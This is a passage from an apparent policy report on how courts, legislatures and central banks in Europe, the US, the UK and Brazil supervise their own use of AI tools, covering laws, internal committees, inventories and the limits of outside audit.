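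The Act may cover court AI unevenly, as two Dutch tools show. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026) describes RechtspraakGPT, the judiciary's own chatbot for memos and presentations. Staff may not use it for judicial decisions or personal data, and its filters block prompts such as "draft a decision", so it seems to fall outside point 8. In early 2025 the Rotterdam district court tested a different tool, which drafted the reasons for sentences that judges had already decided. Clerks and judges revised the drafts, and the court told the parties about the AI. This tool is a harder case, because the Act exempts some systems that only improve finished human work, and a court could argue that the decision was already finished.

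In 2024 another Dutch judge, settling a dispute between neighbours, asked ChatGPT how long solar panels last. This was research into the facts of a case. But the Act classifies a system by the purpose its supplier intends, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT specifically as a tool for courts. A judge's use of a public chatbot could therefore avoid duties that would apply to a product designed for courts.

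The duties for point 8 systems are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. The postponement took effect six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

When the duties do apply, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* requires states to give supervision of point 8 systems to their data protection authorities or to bodies that meet similar conditions of independence. Article 55(3) bars data protection authorities from supervising courts' judicial work. Article 74(8) adds that supervision of point 8 systems "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

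A supervisor can still learn a lot about a tool without investigating judges. Article 74 entitles it to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. It could detect the slant in the hypothetical research tool that describes employers' evidence more favourably than workers' evidence by running the tool on invented cases rather than real files. But it could not find out which judges had relied on the tool, or how heavily. The supervisor's powers are also less clear when a court builds its own tool, because the court is then the supplier.

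### The Court of Justice as its own supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions, but Article 74(9) exempts the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial capacity. The EU's data protection rules for its own institutions contain the same exception. When the judges read "judicial capacity" broadly in the Dutch case, they were interpreting a phrase that also limits outside supervision of themselves.

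The Court has filled part of the gap internally. In 2019 the Court of Justice and the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, each set up a committee of its own members to handle complaints about personal data in cases. Custers and colleagues mention that the institution also has a data protection officer. Its 2023 AI strategy provides for an internal board to govern AI.

The committees oversee only the processing of personal data. They could examine a tool that leaked a litigant's medical history, but might be unable to examine one that left a company's best argument out of a summary, because that error might involve no personal data. An appeal court can usually correct a national judge's mistake, but nobody can appeal against a judgment of the Court of Justice, so the Court has to rely more on its internal checks to catch errors.

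### England and Wales: approval by a steering group

The AI Act does not bind courts in England and Wales, and the government leaves judges' use of AI to the judiciary. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards in December 2025, the Ministry of Justice answered in *Courts* (2025) that the independent judiciary have "their own procedures and policies".

On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It gives guidance on adopting AI to senior judges and the officials who work with them. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges.

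A central steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess each new AI product or use before it goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The group considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues, and staff can raise concerns with it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, provide business-grade data protection and have web access switched off. AI may not decide cases or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The judge must check and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

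The promise of testing has some substance. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's account of pilots in summarising, transcribing and redacting documents, building chronologies and several other tasks. The pilots measured how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The amount of checking matters because a summary that a judge must check line by line saves no time, and a busy judge may stop checking. Publishing the error rates would let lawyers judge the risk for themselves, but neither account mentions a commitment to publish them.

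The statement is vaguer about transparency. It lists transparency among the supports for adopting AI, but neither account describes a duty to tell the parties when a judge has used it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), updated in October 2025, does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Parties may soon face a stricter rule. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that they declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, as Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports.

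The 2025 guidance is for individual judges and covers their daily use of AI. It warns them about bias and invented information, and does not recommend AI for legal research. In the October update, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also reminded judges not to put private information into public AI tools and told them where to report accidental disclosures. The steering group will therefore hear about a leak if the judge notices and reports it. The group has no comparable way to learn that a judge relied on an unapproved chatbot without leaking anything.

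The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) counted 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in civil justice. It also reported that judges, lawyers and litigants are increasingly using ChatGPT and Claude informally. The full review, *AI and justice* (2026), notes that this informal use takes place outside any pilot.

The steering group approves the tools and oversees their testing and deployment, so if a tool performs badly, the group will be reviewing its own decision to approve it. Neither Scottish Legal News nor Rose mentions an outside auditor or routine checks on how individual judges use AI.

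The steering group may soon face a harder test of its independence. In June 2026 the government announced a pilot of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that the assistants would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial. The Ministry of Justice is running the pilot, and the state prosecutes almost all of these cases. The ministry must not influence judges' decisions, yet it would supply the software that describes the case material to them. The steering group is a sensible safeguard against such influence, provided it can refuse a tool that ministers want.

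### Brazil: binding rules and a register

Brazil's National Council of Justice has more power than the English steering group. It makes binding rules for nearly all the country's courts and can discipline judges. Judges hold a majority on the council, with nine of its 15 seats, and the others go to two prosecutors, two lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress.

In March 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 615/2025, which sorts court AI by risk. It bans some uses, including predicting from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will commit a crime, and ranking people by their social situation to judge whether their claims are plausible. High-risk uses include weighing evidence and drawing conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Low-risk uses include transcription, summaries and drafting supporting text for a ruling, as long as the judge supervises the work and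 settles the final version.

The court that develops or buys a system classifies its risk. If the court decides that the system is high-risk, it must assess the system's likely effects, monitor it continuously and audit it regularly. Auditors do not automatically get unrestricted access to the source code. Courts must also register their systems on Sinapses, a national platform that the Council runs. A national committee can change a system's classification, which is useful because courts have an incentive to call their own tools low-risk. The committee includes judges and representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society.

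The resolution's best idea is to require courts to record generative AI use automatically. A judge who uses it to help draft a ruling may choose whether to mention this in the ruling, but the court's internal system must log the use for later monitoring or auditing. Judges therefore don't have to justify every prompt in public, and auditors looking for a slant have a list of the rulings that involved AI, which nobody has in the United States.

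The list will be incomplete, however. The resolution lets judges and staff subscribe privately to a language model, on certain conditions, if their court does not provide one, and a court's system cannot automatically record what happens in a private account. A record that someone used AI also would not show whether the judge had read the evidence the AI summarised.

The Council had acted on a judge's use of AI before the resolution. In November 2023 it gave a federal judge in the state of Acre 15 days to explain a ruling that attributed non-existent precedents to the Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts. The losing side's lawyer could not find the cases. The judge attributed the error to a colleague and blamed the workload. The case resembles those of Neals and Wingate, except that here the demand for an explanation came from a body with power to discipline the judge.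 But it began with a lawyer's complaint about a finished ruling, so it is not evidence that the newer registers and audits work.

The Council also has no authority over the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court. In December 2024 that court introduced its own generative AI tool, MARIA, which helps draft summaries and reports. As in the EU, the court with the most influence over other courts' cases supervises its own use of AI.

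### How well judges supervise judges

Judges seem to ask better questions about court AI than an outsider might. The Dutch judiciary knew which prompts to block in its chatbot. The English pilots examined how much checking a judge must do, which a regulator concerned with product safety could easily overlook. Peer bodies can also examine the details of a live case without letting a minister see them.

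Technical capacity is more doubtful. In a report for the Nuffield Foundation, Natalie Byrom found that senior judges in England and Wales were "inadequately resourced and supported" for their leadership work (Legal Futures, *Senior judiciary "inadequately resourced to deliver leadership"*). That work now includes approving and monitoring AI. Romania had a similar problem when it first made its national ombudsman responsible for data protection. According to Custers and colleagues, the ombudsman reported having no specialised staff in 2004, and Romania set up a separate authority the following year. A judiciary can hire or borrow engineers, but if it borrows them from a justice ministry, it gives up some of the independence that justified peer supervision.

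The best evidence on judges' reluctance to expose colleagues comes from American misconduct complaints unrelated to AI. In 2006 a committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer examined how federal chief judges and judicial councils had handled such complaints. It found problems with the handling of about 3% of a sample of 593 complaints, and of five of the 17 cases that had attracted public attention. Most ordinary complaints come from litigants who are unhappy with a ruling, and they are easy to dismiss correctly. Judges did much worse with the prominent cases, which mattered more. However, the committee that published these findings about the judiciary consisted almost entirely of judges.

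Peer discipline also starts from a suspicion that a particular judge has done something wrong. If hundreds of judges used a biased research tool exactly as instructed, no one would have grounds for a misconduct complaint. To find the bias, a peer body would need staff who routinely test tools and a record of where judges used them. Brazil's rules provide for such a record, and the AI Act's logging duties may eventually provide one for some of the work of European courts.

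## Parliaments that set their own AI rules

The US House and Senate each approve AI tools and write some general rules, but leave more than 500 members' offices to decide how to use the tools. Congress has no equivalent of the national council that oversees the use of AI in Brazil's courts. The European Parliament also makes its own AI rules, but an outside supervisor has power over part of its work.

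### What Congress has approved

The House's first AI policy took effect on 28 August 2024. The Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the chamber's technology and other services, assesses each tool, and the Committee on House Administration approves it for defined uses, as the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported. The House meant this policy as a foundation for later ones, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). In its rules for the Congress that began in January 2025, it told officials to keep adopting AI and to build in the policy's principles. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* reproduces the text. (The foundation is a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology.)

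The House banned staff from using Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, in 2024 but announced a rollout in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that the House bought 6,000 licences and that roughly half were in use by August 2026.

In the Senate, the Sergeant at Arms' office approves AI tools. In 2023 it allowed three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. A framework from October 2025 separates tools for non-sensitive data from tools for official Senate data. The office approved the first tools for official Senate data in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

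| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved assistants, September 2026 | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Who approves them | Committee on House Administration | Sergeant at Arms' chief information officer |
| Full policy published | No | No |
| Known formal punishments of staff | None | None |

*Senate Staff Get Three Approved AI Tools But Agentic Systems Stay Banned* (Chen, 2026) reported that Senate policy explicitly bars AI agents. This looks like a misreading of the March memo, which 404 Media printed in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. The supposed rule closely matches a passage that only reassures staff that Copilot "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email" or other Senate resources by itself. In practice the position is much the same, since Senate offices had no authorisation for the more advanced tools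 in September 2026, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026).

### Who checks, and what outsiders can see

House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot, generating deepfakes, or using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Offenders could in theory lose access, be fired or go to prison. But nobody The Washington Post asked knew of any staff member in either chamber who had been formally disciplined for breaking its AI rules. The House administrator's office would not comment on possible enforcement, and the Senate's did not reply.

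Detecting violations depends mostly on staff reporting colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules. One former senior aide called his office's approach a "free-for-all". Another aide had exported years of text messages and contacts to a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. He knew he was not supposed to enter constituents' data but was unsure about the rest.

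Ignorance of the AI rules in Congress is understandable. The chambers' IT departments avoid telling offices exactly how to use AI because they want members to decide, a POPVOX Foundation trainer told AEI, a Washington think tank. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told Congress that the House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or budget and that approval of a new tool can take more than a year. That delay gives impatient offices a reason to use tools before they are approved.

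Some offices do check how their staff use AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, may not use AI to produce final speeches, and face unannounced spot checks. These checks are the closest thing to an inspection that the Post found, and the senator who orders them employs the staff being checked. The House also has an inspector general, who audits its finances, administration and technology but does not police how members legislate.

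Outsiders have even less information, because freedom of information law does not cover Congress. FedScoop quotes Wilson's complaint that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the criteria for approval. The Committee on House Administration (2024) reported that the House policy requires an inventory of AI uses. Yet the committee, which is responsible for the policy, did not have complete information either. Its scorecard on AI in the legislative branch that December marked several entries on pilots and innovation labs as needing information.

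Spending records give some evidence of AI use in the House. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* found 1,140 purchases of identifiable AI tools between January 2025 and March 2026, worth about $157,000. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times that of a year earlier. The records can show that an office paid for ChatGPT, but not what staff asked it. They also omit free accounts, and no entry names Copilot, which has 6,000 licences. A similar search of Senate records found no AI suppliers, which probably reflects the format of the records more than senators' use of AI.

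One of the purchases was a $300 subscription to Grok, a chatbot that is not among the four approved for the House. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said openly that many staff use Grok and that she prefers it, when she was asked about an amendment to the annual defence bill. Her office had filed the amendment with a summary that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". Using Claude to write the summary broke no House rule, and the public learned of it only because an aide had pasted the timestamp and those words along with the text.

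### Why other branches cannot simply demand the records

In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court extended the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress, to any work by an aide that would be protected if the member did it personally. If an aide asks a chatbot to draft an amendment or prepare hearing questions, the request would therefore probably have the same protection as handwritten notes.

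In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the protection did not cover a senator's newsletters and press releases. So if an office used AI to write a defamatory press release, the victim could sue and might obtain the prompts.

A regulator with a warrant would still have trouble separating protected from unprotected material. In 2006, FBI agents investigating bribery searched a congressman's office. The federal appeals court in Washington held that they had violated the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause by looking through legislative papers before he could claim they were privileged. The appeals court for the western states has since read the clause more narrowly. But an inspector who wanted an office's complete AI chat history would probably have to let the member first remove the legislative chats, where a biased summary could affect a law.

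The Constitution also lets each chamber make its own rules and punish its own members, so Congress can appoint an AI auditor with access to every office. The Speech or Debate Clause protects members from the other branches and from private lawsuits, but it has never stopped Congress from investigating itself.

### The European Parliament's outside supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the European Parliament's use of personal data, but not the Court of Justice's use of it in judicial work. The Supervisor can demand access to the Parliament's data and premises, order it to stop processing personal data, and fine it. The Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the Supervisor, but only the Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor.

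The Supervisor has used these powers against the Parliament, though not over AI. It reprimanded the Parliament in 2019 for how it used NationBuilder, an American campaign software company, in a drive to raise election turnout, and again in 2022 over a Covid-testing website that sent data to the United States. Members of the Parliament had filed the complaint about the website. They can therefore take concerns about their own institution's software to an outside body, and members of Congress have no equivalent.

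These powers are better suited to AI tools that handle letters from constituents than to tools that handle amendments. The letters are full of personal data, including political opinions, which EU law protects especially strictly, while amendments contain very little. The Supervisor also enforces the AI Act within EU institutions, but the Act's high-risk list covers tools meant to influence how people vote in elections, not tools that draft or summarise legislation. A bad summary of amendments could therefore fall outside both laws.

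In February 2026 Politico reported that the Parliament's IT department had switched off built-in AI features on work devices, because some of them sent data to outside servers and the department could not yet tell how much. This is the Parliament's best-known restriction on AI. It was a sensible precaution, but it did not cover chatbots on members' private phones.

The Parliament then began building an alternative, the EPGenAI Hub. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the hub is to give members access to models from several companies on a platform the Parliament controls. The models include ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, according to *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026). The aim is to keep drafts and internal documents out of public chatbots, according to *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament* (PCWPlus,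 July 2026), a Hungarian article that put daily AI users at about 2,100, or a fifth of the Parliament's staff. A shared platform would also make it easier to test the tools and keep logs, although members may not want their own administration to hold a record of everything they ask.

Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* reports that the European Parliament is preparing new recommendations because of a rise in AI-assisted amendments. In November 2026 its president, Roberta Metsola, told a meeting that AI could help draft amendments but that members must remain personally responsible for legislative decisions (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Members from the Irish party Fianna Fáil have already proposed their own limits on AI in speeches and policy, in a draft written with AI's help,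 according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026).

### The international guidelines

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. It advises parliaments to begin with small, low-risk projects, keep people in charge of decisions, and make somebody responsible for AI across the institution. It also recommends training, good data management, and attention to bias and security.

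The House already follows some of this advice. It has an approval process and, on paper, an inventory, but it has done worse on training. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Union has no power to inspect a parliament that adopts but ignores them.

### A tool that misses one kind of argument

Suppose hundreds of congressional offices use the same AI tool to summarise letters about a bill to close small rural post offices. Supporters mostly cite costs, while opponents mostly write about personal experience, such as that of a father who gets his medicine by post and cannot drive. Although nobody designed it to treat the letters differently, the tool leaves out the main argument in 10% of letters that cite figures and 30% of letters that rely on personal experience.

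The people who wrote the letters will not notice, because they never see the summary and vague replies from politicians are common. An organised campaign might notice if it knew it had sent an office 2,000 letters and the member seemed unaware of them, but people who write on their own have no such count.

A careful aide might check 20 letters of each kind and find six omissions among the personal letters and two among the others. Chance often produces a gap that size, so the aide would reasonably keep using the tool. If 100 offices ran the same check and pooled their results, they would have about 600 omissions against 200, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But offices have no reason to share their results, and no unit in Congress is responsible for collecting them.

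The officials who approve the tools could find the fault beforehand by testing them on invented letters that make equally good arguments in different styles. Wilson's testimony describes the House's approval process as a cybersecurity review, which would not include such a test. A rule against entering constituents' information would not prevent the problem either, because an aide could delete every name and still get a slanted summary.

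In the European Parliament, the Supervisor could investigate because the letters contain personal data. It might even argue that a summary that misstates someone's opinion is inaccurate data about that person. But it would need a complaint or a suspicion to start, and the letter writers have neither.

A tool that summarises amendments misleadingly would be easier to catch. An amendment's author knows what it is for and wants colleagues to understand it, and where the text is public, anyone can run the tool and compare the summary with the text. The danger is greatest when there is no time to check. The Washington Examiner reports that huge bills often reach members only hours before a vote, and that offices use AI to get through them. According to Wilson, Congress's research service has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries, despite years of testing AI for the job.

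### Do elections and rival parties make this safe?

Legislatures could argue that they need less supervision than the other institutions in this report. A judge can decide a case alone, but a bill needs hundreds of votes. Its text is public, and the opposition looks for faults in it. A later legislature can repeal a law, whereas an army can't undo a mistaken killing. Voters can also remove members who rely on bad advice.

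Much of this argument is right, and it is a good reason not to put an executive regulator inside a parliament. Rivals are well placed to expose an embarrassing speech, a false claim in debate or a tool that favours one party. The House version of Copilot already refuses to criticise parties or politicians, presumably because both sides would object if it criticised them.

Rivalry between parties is a poor check on a fault that affects both. In the post office example, Republicans and Democrats get the same slanted summaries from the same tool, so neither party has a better summary to compare them with. Voters also cannot punish a member for missing an argument if they don't know the member never saw it.

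Competition also pushes offices to use more AI. A Republican press secretary whose office has strict limits complained to the Post that other offices had an unfair advantage: "We could churn out so many op-eds". People familiar with House operations similarly said that Congress must adopt the tools quickly to keep up with an executive branch that uses AI everywhere. The argument is fair, because a legislature that works too slowly cannot hold a government to account, but it gives no one a reason to spend time testing summaries.

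One House subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. The companies that make these chatbots are among those Congress is trying to regulate. If a chatbot consistently left its maker's sharpest critics off its lists of suggested witnesses, members of both parties would hold hearings that were slightly easier on the company, and the critics would have no way of knowing why they hadn't been called.

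## Central banks: internal audit and limited outside audit

Central banks employ people who can test AI, whereas nobody in Congress has the job of testing the AI summaries its offices rely on. Central bank economists have checked forecasting models for decades, and the banks' risk managers and internal auditors can extend that checking to AI. Outsiders can see much less than these staff can, especially of the work behind interest rate decisions.

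This section covers the AI that central bankers use themselves, including the tools their examiners use on commercial banks. Many central banks also supervise how commercial banks use AI to approve loans or detect fraud, but that is a separate subject.

### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. In a 2023 blog post, Myriam Moufakkir, then its chief services officer, wrote that staff used machine learning to classify data on millions of organisations and to study prices collected from websites. They were also exploring language models for writing code and summarising documents. That same year, ECB economists published a machine-learning method for forecasting the range of likely inflation rates. The bank's supervisors use a tool called Athena to search documents and another, Heimdall, to help them read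 the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed directors.

No EU law requires the ECB to publish a full inventory of the AI systems it uses, so outsiders mostly learn about them from blogs, speeches and research papers.

In 1999 the ECB decided that only its own internal audit directorate would investigate fraud at the bank, which kept out the EU's anti-fraud office. The Court of Justice annulled that decision in *Commission v ECB* (2003), holding that the bank's independence shields its tasks from political pressure but does not exempt it from every rule of EU law. By the same reasoning, a law could let an outsider inspect the ECB's AI, as long as the inspections did not interfere with the bank's decisions on interest rates.

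Existing law allows only limited outside audit. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, may examine only the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB", under Article 27.2 of the bank's statute. Its auditors could ask whether the ECB overpaid for a forecasting tool, and probably whether anyone tested it before use, but they could not conclude that the tool led to the wrong interest rate.

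The auditors also depend on the ECB for documents. In 2018 they reported that the ECB had withheld so much evidence about its crisis management for commercial banks that they could not judge how well that management worked in practice. The two institutions signed an agreement on access to documents in 2019, but it covers bank supervision rather than monetary policy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor has the same powers over the ECB as over the European Parliament. It could use them to examine Heimdall, which handles personal data about bank directors, but not an inflation model built on supermarket prices, which contains no personal data. The Supervisor's role under the AI Act adds little, because the Act's high-risk list does not include monetary policy. The main check on AI used in forecasting is therefore the ECB's internal audit directorate, which reports to the bank's own Executive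 Board.

### The Federal Reserve's inventory

The Federal Reserve, which consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks, publishes more. The Board must follow M-25-21, the White House budget office's AI memorandum. The Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists 38 individual uses, of which 16 are deployed, seven are pilots and 15 are in development.

One model, in service since 2019, estimates the probability of an unspecified "economic event" in the next 12 months. Others measure sentiment from manufacturers' survey answers and supply bottlenecks from reports on regional business conditions. The Board's bank supervisors use AI to spot odd figures in banks' filings and to sort community banks by risk, which affects how intensively examiners inspect them. The inspector general's office is testing a tool that transcribes body-camera recordings.

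A separate list covers routine uses. Drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and searching the Board's own information each have between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users.

This is far more than either chamber of Congress publishes, but it reveals little about risk. The Board rated all 38 uses "not high-impact" and entered "n/a" in every row of the column for justifying that rating. It left the risk management section blank because agencies complete it only for high-impact uses. The ratings may well be correct, because M-25-21 focuses on decisions about people's rights and safety, and no single model is the principal basis for an interest rate. But the disclosure doesn't show how the Board tested the models or how often they are wrong.

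The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* describes how staff decide whether an AI use is high-impact. They first ask whether the use is limited to experiments or research, and if it isn't, they compare it with the memorandum's categories. Separating research from other uses is awkward at a central bank, because a model from a research paper can supply a chart for a policy briefing a year later.

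The inventory also covers only the Board's work and tasks it delegates to the Reserve Banks. It excludes the Reserve Banks' own research, although their presidents take part in the meetings that set interest rates and bring their staff's analysis.

The Board is better placed than Congress to catch staff who break its AI rules. According to the plan, the Board monitors AI use for unusual activity and can shut down uses that violate its policy, which staff read on an internal website.

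The plan is also evidence that the Federal Reserve Board follows presidential instructions on AI despite its independence, although the example is a harmless change of name. After an executive order in September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its programme's name, and its chief AI officer became the Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

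### Who may audit the Federal Reserve

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine much of what the Federal Reserve does. But the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* bars it from auditing "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters," transactions directed by the Fed's rate-setting committee, and related internal discussions. Congress loosened these limits slightly in 2010, when GAO says it gained the power to audit the operations and procedures of Fed credit facilities and certain open market transactions.

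GAO could therefore audit the Board's purchase of chatbots, or the model that sorts community banks by risk. An inflation model is a harder case because officials deliberate over its output, even though the software itself is not a deliberation. The statute leaves unclear whether GAO could audit such a model, so the Fed would have a plausible reason to refuse.

The St. Louis Fed's *Is the Fed Audited?* defends the exclusion by arguing that there are "no clear-cut standards" for auditing policy decisions as there are for financial statements. This is a fair point about the decision to raise rates, on which competent economists disagree, but a weak reason not to audit a forecasting model, since anyone can compare its past forecasts with what happened.

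The Board's inspector general has wider access than GAO. The chair appoints the inspector general, and removal requires the agreement of two-thirds of the governors. However, the chair can stop an audit that needs access to policy deliberations, or to the documents behind them, if disclosure could move markets. A chair could stop an audit of the Board's inflation models on those grounds. The chair must give written reasons, which the inspector general forwards to Congress.

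So far the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) seems to have had other priorities. Its *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) listed AI for the first time, ninth out of ten. The highlights of its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September, include building costs, insider risks and employees leaving with sensitive files, but no audit of an AI model.

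| Reviewer | Inflation model used in setting rates | Tool for supervising banks | Office chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB internal audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Court of Auditors | Efficiency of management only | Efficiency of management only | Efficiency of management only |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Only if it handles personal data | Only if it handles personal data | Its handling of personal data |
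| Federal Reserve inspector general | Yes, unless the chair stops the audit | Yes | Yes |
| GAO | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

### The three lines of defence

Because central banks get so little outside review, their internal checks matter more. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a bank and research centre, published *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* in January 2025. The report, produced by a task force of central banks in the Americas that included the Federal Reserve, recommends the "three lines of defence", a model that banks already use for other risks.

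Suppose a central bank's research department wants a language model to read thousands of company statements and turn them into an index of price pressure.

1. **The research department** is the first line. It owns the risk because it uses the tool. It has to decide whether the index is worth having, identify what could go wrong, test the model's accuracy and bias, and keep monitoring it. It should look for "data drift", which happens when companies start writing differently from the way they wrote when the department tested the model.
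2. **The risk function** is the second line. It writes the bank's rules for AI, challenges the research department's assessment and checks that the department follows the rules. It might object, for example, that the department had tested the model only on statements from large companies.
3. **Internal audit** is the third line. Its staff neither built the index nor approved it. They check whether the first two lines did their jobs, by inspecting the test records or repeating some of the tests, and they report to the bank's leadership.

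Internal audit handles secrecy well because the bank's own auditors can read confidential forecasts without anyone sending them outside. They can also return every year, and they know the institution well enough to notice when a department's paperwork is suspiciously neat.

Internal auditors work for the people whose decisions they may have to criticise. If the governor likes a price index and quotes it in speeches, an auditor who finds it unreliable has nowhere else to take the finding. Internal audits are also often confidential, so parliament and the public may never learn that an auditor objected.

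The BIS also recommends ten actions, including an AI committee, an inventory of tools, regular monitoring and incident reports. These are all sensible, but the bank would carry them out itself, and the incident reports would go to its own AI committee.

### What the surveys found

The widest survey comes from the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, and covered 60 jurisdictions in September and October 2024 (Naudon, 2026, *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML*). *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks*, by Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, reports that most uses were still experimental and few were part of daily operations. Governance was at an early stage, particularly in emerging economies, and individual departments had introduced most tools as they saw fit. This makes oversight difficult for second-line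 risk managers, who cannot challenge tools they don't know about.

*Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) is a later survey of institutions in Asia and the Pacific by the SEACEN Centre, which does research and training for the region's central banks. The centre approached 33 institutions, and 19 replied.

| Answer | Institutions | Share of the 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 17 | 89% |
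| Use AI in the monetary policy department | 9 | 47% |
| Use AI in internal audit | 3 | 16% |
| Associate AI with information security risk | 18 | 95% |
| Associate AI with third-party risk | 16 | 84% |
| Associate AI with opaque or unaccountable models | 15 | 79% |
| Associate AI with model risk | 11 | 58% |
| Associate AI with a lack of skilled staff | 10 | 53% |

Third-party risk here means dependence on outside suppliers, and model risk means the danger that a model is simply wrong.

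The 89% figure may overstate AI use. The SEACEN Centre counted pilots and small departmental experiments, and banks with no AI to describe may have been less likely to reply. If none of the 14 institutions that did not reply used AI, the true share would be about half. The answers also conflict slightly, since 17 institutions said they used AI but 18 reported using it for economic analysis.

AI use appears much lower when central banks are asked specifically about their core operations. In a survey of ten central banks by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, more than 60% said AI did not yet support these operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*.

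The SEACEN Centre's published questions cover tools, departments, benefits, risks, budgets and culture. They do not cover whether an internal auditor had ever examined an AI model, what the audit found, or whether anyone outside the bank had examined one. The centre also did not ask how often the tools had made mistakes or whether their output had reached a rate-setting meeting. The results summarised by Araujo and colleagues do not cover these points either. The surveys are therefore decent evidence of what central bankers worry about, but they reveal little about whether the banks' checks work.

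Nearly all the institutions were concerned about leaks, but only slightly more than half about the model being wrong. A leak embarrasses the bank immediately, while a slightly wrong forecast is hard to notice because forecasts are usually slightly wrong.

### Are existing risk frameworks enough?

The BIS task force found no "entirely new approaches" to managing AI risks and recommended adapting existing ones. There is a good case for this, because central banks already know how to validate models, classify secret data and vet suppliers. A new AI department would need years to learn what the existing risk managers know, and researchers would soon have to complete paperwork for both.

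But adapting a security framework to AI helps only if the framework already works. BIS wrote that information security programmes built on established standards "will continue to be adequate" for AI, with some modification. About a year later, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Board's information security programme was no longer effective, according to American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*.

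The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026) found that the Board does not "proactively or effectively" manage the risk from its own staff. In July 2026 a court sentenced a former senior adviser to 38 months in prison for lying to investigators about sharing restricted information with Chinese intelligence operatives. The Board has given more than a thousand people chatbots that can search its internal information. Unless it restricts what each person can search, a dishonest employee could use a chatbot to gather in an afternoon information that once took months to collect.

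BIS also seems to underestimate the risk of ordinary office tools. It considers them generally less risky than new AI projects, partly because it sees existing models as stable and predictable. But suppliers update chatbots often, and a chatbot's summary of an economic report can influence a policy briefing even if the bank classes the tool as routine. Office tools are by far the most widely used AI tools at the Fed, and the inventory gives each of them one line.

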